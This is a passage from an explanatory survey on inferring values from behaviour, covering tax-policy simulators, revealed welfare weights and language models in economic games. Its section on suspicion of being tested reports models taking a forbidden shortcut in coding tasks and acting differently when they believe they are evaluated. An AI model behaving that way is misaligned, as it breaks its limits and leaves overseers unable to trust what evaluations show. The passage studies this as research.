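Later simulators add other decisions and institutions. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) uses an economy called TaxAI, in which households also choose how much to save. It adds a basic income and rewards the government for growth, low inequality or both. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) has several governments that tax their own households and compete with each other. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), a planner that cannot see workers' skills achieved about the same productivity as a standard learning method but much more equality.

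Simulated economies have also grown larger. *JaxMARL-BC* (2026) trains them in seconds and can handle hundreds of thousands of learning agents. Single-agent IRL may be more reliable in a larger population, because each worker has less influence on the others, but it is less reliable when governments compete, because the tax rules then depend on several learners.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the workers and planner with language models. Each of up to 100 workers chose how many hours to work and had a short biography, such as that of an entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. The planner's taxes raised social welfare by 93% over US rates. A search that started from the planner's solution found taxes that raised welfare by 114%, which undermines the abstract's claim that the planner improves on Saez solutions.

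In one version, workers also lost utility when they were dissatisfied with their taxes. An observer who saw a worker cut its hours could not tell whether it objected to the tax or had less to gain from working. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on jobs, warns that simulations of this kind may reflect the language model's biases more than the behaviour of the population the model represents.

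### What workers' hours reveal

A 2021 preprint of *The AI Economist* by Zheng, Trott and colleagues describes a simpler economy, in which we can calculate exactly how a selfish worker responds to tax. Each of 100 workers chooses once how many hours to work, and wants to maximise

income after tax and rebate − 0.0005 × hours^3.5.

A selfish worker who earns 20 an hour works 42 hours without taxes. Under a flat 50% tax, it keeps half its earnings, gets back 1% of its own tax through the shared rebate, and works 32 hours. An observer who ignored the tax would conclude that the worker's dislike of work had almost doubled, and would expect it to keep working 32 hours after a tax cut.

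Taxes can also reveal altruism, because they turn part of a person's work into a gift to everyone else. Suppose the worker gives each other worker's income a weight of λ. If w is the hourly wage and τ the tax rate, then

hours = [w·(1 − 0.99·τ·(1 − λ)) / 0.00175]^0.4.

Without taxes, λ has no effect on hours. At λ = 1, taxes have no effect, because the worker values the money equally whoever gets it. The table shows hours for three workers. The third is selfish, but a different labour cost makes its hours less responsive to pay, with an exponent of 0.17 instead of 0.4.

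| Worker | No tax | 50% tax | 80% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 42 | 32 | 22 |
| Altruistic (λ = 0.5) | 42 | 37 | 34 |
| Selfish, less responsive to pay | 42 | 37 | 32 |

An observer who saw only the first two tax rates could not tell the altruist from the less responsive selfish worker. At the third rate their hours differ by only two, and the observer can use that difference to tell them apart only with the right formula for the cost of labour.

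### Inference when the planner is also learning

In this simple economy, one worker's best choice does not depend on what the others do, but in Gather-Trade-Build it does. Zheng and colleagues found that a higher tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins reduced the incomes of the two least skilled workers, who never earned that much. The most skilled worker bought fewer materials, so prices and sales fell. An observer who studied a gatherer alone would see its income fall even though its own tax rate had not changed.

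Workers also plan across tax years. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% on anything above that. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 coins in tax, while someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays 60. The most skilled simulated workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes in this way. An observer who looked at each year separately might think their taste for work kept changing.

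The planner learns at the same time as the workers. When it changes the taxes, the workers' best choices change, and as the workers adapt, the best taxes change too. Zheng and colleagues found that training became unstable if high taxes came too early, because workers lost money even on sensible actions. They therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then gradually raised the maximum rate from 10% to 100%, and made the planner choose more randomly at first.

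This makes it difficult to infer values from the training record. It helps to observe fully trained workers under many different tax rates, but rates vary most early in training, when the workers are still learning. By the time the workers' behaviour has settled, the planner's tax rates have too. An experimenter could avoid this problem by stopping the planner's training, setting tax rates at random, and giving the workers time to adapt to each set of rates before recording their behaviour.

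No published study appears to have tried to infer workers' social preferences from play in Gather-Trade-Build. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) describes a possible test case. It extends the simulator with votes and with trade in houses and building skills, and an earlier version of the work gave workers inequality-aversion coefficients like Fehr and Schmidt's α and β. Researchers could test inference methods on these workers, as they could on Hughes and colleagues' agents. Zheng and colleagues' workers are all selfish, so testing a method on them would show only whether it wrongly finds altruism or spite.

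### Working back from taxes to values

A social welfare function does for a whole group what a reward function does for one agent, assigning a number to each outcome. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) raises the question of which social welfare function a given policy maximises. Economists have asked this about taxes, using formulas that normally recommend a tax rate for given values. For the highest incomes, the formula is

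τ = (1 − g)/(1 − g + a·e),

where τ is the top tax rate and g is the value the government puts on an extra dollar for a top earner, compared with a dollar of public money. The number a describes how far top incomes extend above the threshold for the top rate, and e, the elasticity, measures how strongly those incomes respond to tax. Solving for g gives

g = 1 − a·e·τ/(1 − τ).

Suppose a top rate of 50% applies to income above $200,000, and people above this threshold earn $600,000 on average. Then a = 600/(600 − 200) = 1.5. If the government raises the rate by one percentage point, an average top earner owes $4,000 more. They also keep 49 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, which is 2% less. If e is 0.25, their income falls by 0.5%, or $3,000, and the government loses about $1,500 in tax on it. The government therefore gains $2,500, and the top earner is $4,000 worse off. If the government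 considers 50% the right rate, it must value this gain and this loss equally, so g is 2,500/4,000 = 0.625.

If e is 0.5, the government loses $3,000 and its net gain is only $1,000, so g is 0.25. The same tax rate implies very different values depending on how people respond to tax. If e is 0.8, the government loses $4,800 and g is −0.2. A lower rate would then raise more money and leave top earners better off, so a government that keeps the rate at 50% behaves as if it wanted them to have less.

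These calculations use the true elasticity, but the government sets the tax rate using the elasticity it believes in. If its g is 0.625 and it thinks e is 0.25 when e is really 0.5, it will choose a rate of 50%, and an observer who knows the true elasticity will infer a g of 0.25. This is the same problem as A's outdated belief about B in the prisoner's dilemma.

Zheng and colleagues explain that g combines the weight a government gives to someone's well-being with how much an extra dollar adds to it. A low g for the rich therefore does not necessarily mean that the government cares less about them. If a dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone with ten times the income, a government that weighs everyone's well-being equally will still have a low g for top earners. To separate the two parts, an observer needs to know how much people benefit from extra money.

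Results from Gather-Trade-Build show that e is hard to measure. Zheng and colleagues estimated it in two ways. A standard regression of incomes on taxes gave 0.87, but the Saez formula produced the best taxes with a value of about 3. They attribute much of the gap to interactions between workers, which the regression misses. Suppose a planner gives top earners no weight and uses e = 3. With a = 1.5, it sets a top rate of 18%. An observer who uses 0.87 will infer a g of 0.71 and wrongly conclude that the planner cares a good deal about top earners.

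Different goals can also lead to similar taxes. In the main scenario, with four workers, the planner learned similar schedules whether it maximised equality times productivity or weighted utility. With ten workers, the schedules differed. An observer of the four-worker economy would therefore have little evidence about which goal the planner had.

### Published estimates for real governments

Bourguignon and Spadaro (2012), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, applied this reasoning to France. They found that under some plausible assumptions about how people respond to tax, the French system implied negative weights for the richest taxpayers. A government might hold such values, or it might have underestimated how strongly people respond to high tax rates.

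In *Revealed Social Preferences of Dutch Political Parties* (2017), Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman inferred the weight each party gave to people at different incomes from the detailed tax proposals in its election programme. All the parties gave more weight to people on middle incomes than to the poor, and almost none to the rich. It is hard to find a moral theory that ranks people this way, but a party that needs votes has a clear reason to do so. The parties' weights were also close to those implied by the existing tax system, which suggests that they reflect that system as well as the parties' values.

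*Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (Hendren, 2020) estimates from US tax returns that the tax system implies a weight on the poor about 1.5 to 2 times that on the rich. Hendren interprets these weights as the cost of moving money between people through the tax system. This interpretation is safer because it does not assume that the government chose taxes to match its values.

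One general objection to inferring values from taxes is that taxes result from political bargaining, and the Dutch results support it. Karten and colleagues produced an extreme case in a simulation where three workers voted on who should set the taxes. Two of them repeatedly put each other in charge, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. Each worker was pursuing its own utility, and the outcome depended on which two formed a majority, but an observer who assumed a single planner would infer that this society values the third worker less.

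Even a single planner can appear to have values it lacks. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained a planner to distribute money from a shared pool to four people. Each person could keep the money or return some of it, and whatever they returned grew. The planner's only goal was to maximise the total people kept over the whole game.

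With real players, the planner produced a much larger total than rules that shared the money equally or in proportion to what each person had returned. It also left players more equal than the proportional rule did, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. The planner briefly gave less to people who returned little, then included them again, because the pool grew best when everyone took part. It was rewarded only for efficiency, but an observer might infer a concern for equality. To tell whether the planner was pursuing equality or efficiency, the observer would need to see it choose when a more equal division lowers the total.

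### Learning a welfare function from decisions

Taxes show a government's response to one situation at a time. A record of many separate decisions could reveal more, if the observer knows how each option would have affected everyone. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, studied how much data this takes. They assume that the decision-maker maximises a power mean,

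M = (Σ w_i·u_i^p)^(1/p),

where u_i is person i's utility, w_i is the weight that person gets, and the weights add up to 1. At p = 1 and equal weights, maximising M means maximising total utility. As p falls, worse-off people count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity, only the worst-off person matters. At p = 0 the formula becomes a product of utilities, which economists call Nash welfare. The parameter p plays the same role as ρ in the formula for dividing money, but here it describes someone deciding for a group.

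Suppose an official weighs two people equally and has to choose between policies that affect them. One policy gives them utilities of 9 and 1. If the official prefers 4 each to this policy, p must be below 0.5. If the official prefers this policy to 3 each, p must be above 0. An official who makes both choices therefore has a p between 0 and 0.5.

An observer who doesn't know the weights can infer much less from the same decisions. An official with p = −1, who cares strongly about whoever is worse off, would make both choices if the first person had 80% of the weight. An official who maximises a weighted total and gives the first person 30% would also make them. The observer cannot distinguish concern for the worse-off from favouritism without seeing decisions in which the two people change places.

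Pardeshi and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows with the size of the group. The number of comparisons needed to predict new decisions grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, d, when the weights are known, but with d·log d when they are unknown. In the second case, going from 18 people to 36 takes about two and a half times as many comparisons. If a known share r of the recorded choices are wrong at random, the observer needs about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many comparisons, or four times as many when a quarter are wrong.

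Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm with data from a US charity that distributes donated food. Earlier researchers had estimated how much 18 donors, volunteers, staff members and recipient organisations valued each possible destination. Pardeshi and colleagues chose a value of p and a set of weights, used them to generate noisy decisions, and tried to recover p and the weights from those decisions. The estimates improved with more data and less noise. This shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but it does not test whether real officials maximise a power mean.

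The estimates of p varied more when its true value was negative. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that this is because changes in p affect decisions less in that range. For utilities of 9 and 1 with equal weights, M falls from 5 to 3 as p goes from 1 to 0, but only from 1.15 to 1 as p goes from −5 to minus infinity. An observer can therefore easily tell someone who maximises the total from someone who favours the worse-off, but will find it hard to tell how strongly the second person favours them.

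### What votes leave out

A planner could ask people which values it should have instead of inferring a government's values. *Social Environment Design (SED)* proposes that people vote on the value of p that an AI planner uses, though it gives no numerical results. In most votes, people choose between policies rather than stating a p, so the planner has to infer from their choices how the policies affect their well-being.

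One choice per person is often too little information to tell which policy a more egalitarian goal would favour. Suppose half the population values policy X at 9 and the other half values it at 1, while everyone values policy Y at 5. The vote is split evenly and the totals are equal, but anyone who cares about equality should prefer Y. If we swap the values of the two policies, the vote is still split evenly, but X is now the more equal one. The votes cannot distinguish these cases because they don't record how strongly anyone feels. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same problem when each person makes a single comparison between two AI answers.

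*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves that one comparison per voter is enough to identify the average voter, and so choose a policy that comes close to maximising total welfare. Two comparisons per voter are enough to identify the full distribution of preferences, because the observer can see which answers the same voter gives together. A planner could then apply any welfare function, including one that protects a minority. But estimating the full distribution takes far more voters than estimating the average, so a planner with limited data will know much more about which policies raise total welfare than about who would lose from them.

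## Language models playing economic games

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions about policies, whereas a voter may answer only one or two. They can also restart a model from the same point in a game, match it with any partner and tell it exactly how that partner will behave. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an observer who never saw A defect could not know how B would have responded. If A and B are language models, the observer can go back to round 30, make A defect and see what B does. Researchers can also instruct or train a model to hold particular values, then check whether their inference method recovers those values.

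Researchers can sometimes measure a language model's preferences without counting its choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the fact that a model forced to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word) selects it by the Boltzmann rule. The model computes a score for each option, and the gaps between the scores show how strongly it favours one over another. The experimenter controls part of the noise, usually through a "temperature" setting that divides the scores, so halving the temperature doubles k, the multiplier on the scores in the Boltzmann rule. A model that chose an even split 80% of the time would then choose it 94% of the time, and an observer who did not know about the setting would think the preference had become twice as strong.

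### Generous offers and low demands

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) gave models some of Charness and Rabin's dictator games, with or without an instruction to care only about fairness, the total payoff or their own payoff. In one of these games, the chooser can take 600 and leave 400, or take 300 and leave 700. The first option gives the chooser more and splits the total more evenly, and the totals are the same, so choosing it is consistent with all three instructions.

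*LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the Fehr-Schmidt formula to ultimatum games. Models had a higher β than people, which makes proposers more generous, and a lower α, which makes responders less likely to refuse low offers. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma, with α at about 0.454 and β at about 0.542. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α in people. Gemma also accepted any positive offer, which is hard to reconcile with the estimated α, because the formula predicts that a responder with an α of 0.454 will refuse anything below about 24% of the sum. A responder who accepts $1 out of $10 has an α of at most 1/8.

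*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four families of models with human data from Mei and colleagues (2024). GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did in the dictator game. As responders in the ultimatum game, GPT, Qwen and Llama would accept less than people, and GPT would accept as little as $1 in all 100 runs. Models that were generous in one game were not reliably generous in another. In a public goods game, DeepSeek contributed more than people and Qwen contributed less, although both had given more than people in the dictator game.

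Studies also disagree about how much models value equality. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that most models favoured equal splits in dictator-style games, and its Fehr-Schmidt estimates implied more inequality aversion than experiments usually find in people. By contrast, *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models put efficiency first. In one problem with a single perfectly equal allocation, people chose it 32.6% of the time, GPT-4o chose it 1% of the time, and the other models never did. The models still ignored equal allocations when the researchers made the alternatives much more unequal.

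The choice of problems may explain some of this disagreement. In the standard dictator game, for example, an even split does not reduce the total payoff, so it is weak evidence of inequality aversion.

### Offers above half

In *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), some models playing the ultimatum game offered the responder more than half. Araujo and Uhlig found that the models' reasoning was about the risk of refusal. A selfish proposer who offers 55% and is certain of acceptance keeps 45%, which beats an even split only if the proposer expects responders to refuse more than 10% of even splits. An observer who assumed that the proposer thought even splits were safe would instead infer strong altruism, with a λ of at least 1. The written reasoning does not settle which motive explains the offers, because the text a model produces before its answer may not be what determined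 the answer.

Gu, in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. Stakes ranged from $10 to $10,000, a human or an AI could play either role, and the models made 6,832 offers and gave 8,532 responses. All five offered between 30% and 47%, and the extreme offers disappeared. Gu used consumer chatbots, whereas the earlier experiment used research-grade models, so the difference could come from the models or from instructions that companies add to their products.

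A proposer who worries about refusal should offer more in an ultimatum game than in a dictator game. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, found that only five of ten leading models did so. A model could fail this test because it splits evenly in both games or because it does not account for the responder's power to refuse.

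### Fifteen tests and three games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether language models' values, measured in simple choices, predict their play in games. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each took fifteen choice tests, ten of them established, such as dictator games with varying prices. Each also played three games with a scripted partner whose rule the model knew.

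The games lasted one to five rounds. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, a contributed token returned less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the pair. In the collective-risk game, the players could lose part of what they had kept if their joint contribution fell below a threshold. In the common-pool game, they drew on a shared stock that could collapse. Choices also changed a visible environmental score that did not affect the players' earnings.

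With x for the model's total payoff, y for its partner's and E for the environmental score, the utility function, apart from a constant scale, was

U = θ_m·[(1 − θ_a)·x + θ_a·y] − θ_eq·|x − y| + θ_env·E.

Here θ_m is the weight on money and θ_a is the partner's share of that weight. A θ_a of 0 means selfish preferences, and 0.5 is equivalent to λ = 1. A positive θ_eq means a preference for equal payoffs, and a negative one means a preference for unequal payoffs. The absolute values of θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env add up to 1.

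If we set the environment aside, this formula is equivalent to the Fehr-Schmidt formula with

α = θ_eq/θ_m − θ_a and β = θ_eq/θ_m + θ_a.

Since θ_a cannot be negative, α cannot exceed β. The formula can therefore describe Gemma's earlier estimates but not a person who minds being behind more than being ahead, so it would be a poor basis for comparing models with people.

Abels and colleagues estimated these weights together with the model's mistakes. They represented mistakes by combining the Boltzmann rule with discounting of later rounds, a chance of looking only one round ahead, a tendency to repeat the last choice, and a chance of choosing at random. They generated 500 scenarios per game and ran 100 of them ten times and the rest once, for a total of 1,400 runs per game for each model under each set of instructions.

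Without instructions about values, all three models seemed efficiency-seeking in the tests and selfish in the games. The estimate of θ_a was about 0.5 in the tests and close to 0 in every game. The weight on equality was close to 0 in both. The environmental weight was high in the tests and lower in the games, and it was close to 0 in the common-pool game.

Suppose that in the last round of a public goods game, a contributed token returns 0.4 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. Leaving the environment aside, a model with a θ_a of 0.5 should contribute everything, because the partner gains more than the model loses, while a model with a θ_a of 0 should contribute nothing. Abels and colleagues compared the tests' predictions with real last-round choices. Every model earned more for itself in every game than the tests predicted, and poor planning cannot explain this because no later round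 could affect the choices. The gap was especially clear for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where their partners earned little.

The partners did better in the other two games, but this is not evidence of altruism. Suppose the threshold in the collective-risk game is 10, the model starts with 10, its partner always contributes 5, and missing the threshold brings a 90% chance of losing everything. The model keeps 5 if it contributes 5, but only 1 on average if it contributes nothing. A selfish model would therefore contribute 5 for its own benefit, which also protects its partner. An observer needs scenarios with other thresholds and risks to distinguish it from an altruistic model.

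### Instructions as known values

To check the method, Abels and colleagues wrote 24 sets of instructions, or personas, 23 of which had definite target weights. The table compares some of these targets with the average estimates.

| Instruction | Weight | Target | Games | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within money, only one's own payoff counts | θ_a | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Within money, only the partner's payoff counts | θ_a | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
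| Only reducing the payoff gap counts | θ_eq | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Widening the gap gets half the weight | θ_eq | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Only money counts | θ_m | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Only the environment counts | θ_env | 1 | 0.88, 0.99 and 0.42 | 0.95 |

The three figures in the last row are for the public goods, collective-risk and common-pool games. The method clearly separates extreme instructions but is less reliable for intermediate ones. For example, when the target weights on money were 1/3 and 1/2, the average estimates in the games were 0.47 and 0.48.

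Instructing a model to follow certain values is a weaker check on the estimation method than building a reward into a learning program, as Hughes and colleagues did with their inequality-averse agents. If the estimate misses the target, either the method failed or the model did not follow the instruction. Abels and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by predicting choices in scenarios left out of the fitting. Predictions were better when they estimated the weights than when they fixed them at the targets, even when they re-estimated the mistakes in both cases. This is good evidence that the models departed from their instructions in a regular way, but weaker evidence that they had different values, because the estimated weights can also reflect habits that the formula for mistakes leaves out. Running a simple program with known weights through the same scenarios would show how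 much of the error comes from the method.

Estimates from one game also helped to predict play in another. Abels and colleagues carried over both the weights and the estimated mistakes, and usually predicted the exact choice at least as well as an ideal player with the target weights did. The collective-risk game was the best source for predicting the other two. But each model in these comparisons had the same instruction in both games, so the results show that an instruction has similar effects in different games, which does not require the model to have any values of its own.

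### Models playing one another

Inferring an agent's values is much easier when its partner is scripted and follows a known rule. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) instead studied repeated games between models, in which the sum of their actions sets a price that determines their payoffs. It fitted one parameter for trust and one for inequality aversion. Trust grew as the agents made concessions to each other, then collapsed as the end of the game approached. A selfish player who cooperates so that its partner keeps cooperating would also stop near the end, so the trust parameter may partly reflect how many rounds are left.

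When two agents valued the outcome similarly, they acted alike, and one passed up the move with the highest immediate payoff. When their valuations were far apart, both played their immediate best responses. The switch between these patterns was sudden. The restraint could be explained by inequality aversion, or by self-interest if cooperation stops being worthwhile for one agent once the valuations differ enough.

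The experiment also varied what agents could see. In groups of more than two, the agents cooperated when they saw everyone's actions but behaved erratically when they saw only the total, even though the total determines the payoffs. The paper attributes this to a built-in notion of fairness in the models. An agent does need to see the others' separate actions to compare itself with each of them, but an agent that has trouble working out what a total implies would struggle in the same way.

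Akata and colleagues' *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) tested GPT-4 and other models that are now old. According to the summary in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), the models did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, such as versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and poorly in games that require coordination.

Poor coordination can look like spite. Suppose that at the one-lane bridge, one driver goes in odd rounds and waits in even ones, while a model goes in every round. The model averages 1.5 per round and the other driver 0.5. If the model had taken turns, each would have averaged 2. An observer who assumes the model understood this will infer a λ of −1/3 or lower, but the model may have missed the pattern.

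*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* also concludes that models differ from people in a consistent direction: they are fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash equilibrium. These are different directions, because in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma played for money, cooperating more means moving away from the Nash equilibrium.

### Wording and familiar games

Abels and colleagues used one wording for each game and each persona, so different wording could change their estimates. Cook and colleagues found that hiding the social context of an allocation made models maximise their own payoff more. Control vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activity to steer its behaviour, had the same effect. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, models chose coherently between risky options but also responded to features that should not matter economically.

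A researcher can measure some of these effects and remove them. Suppose a model chooses an equal split 80% of the time when that option is listed first and 55% when it is listed second. The log odds of choosing it are 1.39 and 0.20. If the effect of position adds to the model's preference on this scale, the preference is the average, 0.79, and being listed first adds 0.59. An observer who used only the first order would overestimate the preference by about three quarters. Researchers can easily change the order, but they can't list every irrelevant feature of a prompt.

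Models' training data probably also describes the dictator and ultimatum games and how people usually play them. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that models' answers about preferences become more human-like as the models become larger or more advanced. This could mean that better models acquire human values, or that they learn more about how people behave in experiments.

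A model that repeats a familiar answer can pass the standard consistency test. For example, a model may have learned that fair people give half, and so give 50 of 100 tokens whatever each token given is worth. Someone maximising the CES function with a = 0.5 and ρ = 0 would make exactly the same choices, so the model would pass perfectly and its choices would appear to reflect a moderate position between efficiency and equality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that models look rational in some narrow areas and fragile in others, with results that depend on the prompt, the model and its version.

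Familiarity might also explain the gap that Abels and colleagues found, since ten of their fifteen tests were established ones, while the games had randomly generated payoffs. But the games were also longer and more complicated, so the gap may not be due to familiarity. To test this, researchers could give models a familiar test and a version with the same payoffs set in a story about something other than sharing money.

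*General Social Agents* (2025) adjusts agents' concern for efficiency, self-interest and equality to match people's choices in six of Charness and Rabin's games. As a control, it also tries agents with irrelevant tastes, such as a liking for taxidermy or swimming. If these tastes can also be tuned to match people's choices in those games, a good match is weak evidence about values, and only predictions for new games can provide better evidence.

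### Suspicion of being tested

Dividing imaginary tokens with a stranger is easy to recognise as an experiment. Levitt and List argued that people are more generous when they know someone is studying them, and some recent models also change their behaviour when they believe they are being tested. The clearest numbers come from a small, tentative experiment on coding tasks in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

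Under the Boltzmann rule with k = 1, the added line lowered the apparent value of the shortcut by 1.9 for Fable 5.2 and 0.16 for Fable 5.1. If a model similarly became more generous, a dictator game would measure how it treats people when it thinks someone is checking. Running the game with and without one line about testing would be an easy way to see whether the model's generosity changes.

Models may also suspect a test without any such line. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, a judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, an observer cannot correct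 an inferred λ for this effect. Reading a model's reasoning may not solve the problem either. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Stable values or responses to a prompt

The fitted weights may describe values that a model holds across situations, though mistakes and unusual prompts partly hide them, or they may only summarise how the model responds to one kind of prompt. Abels and colleagues' games give some support to the first reading, because all three uninstructed models put almost no weight on their partner's payoff, whether they were contributing to a shared pot, avoiding a loss or managing a resource.

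The tests support the second reading. In them, the same three models valued their own and the other player's payoffs about equally. On this measure, the models differed less from one another within each setting than each model differed between settings. If altruism were a stable trait that varied between models, we would expect the reverse. All three might share one stable set of values that the formula does not capture, such as a rule of being generous in simple choices and competitive in games. But an observer would then have to learn that rule, which a single λ would not describe.

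The second reading is enough for a company that uses one model with fixed instructions for one kind of negotiation, because weights fitted to similar negotiations may predict that combination's behavior well. Someone who wants to know how the model will treat people in an unfamiliar situation needs the first reading to be true. A direct test would be to reword each game in twenty ways, without personas, and estimate the weights separately for each wording. If the weights differed more between wordings than between models, they would reflect the prompts more than the models.
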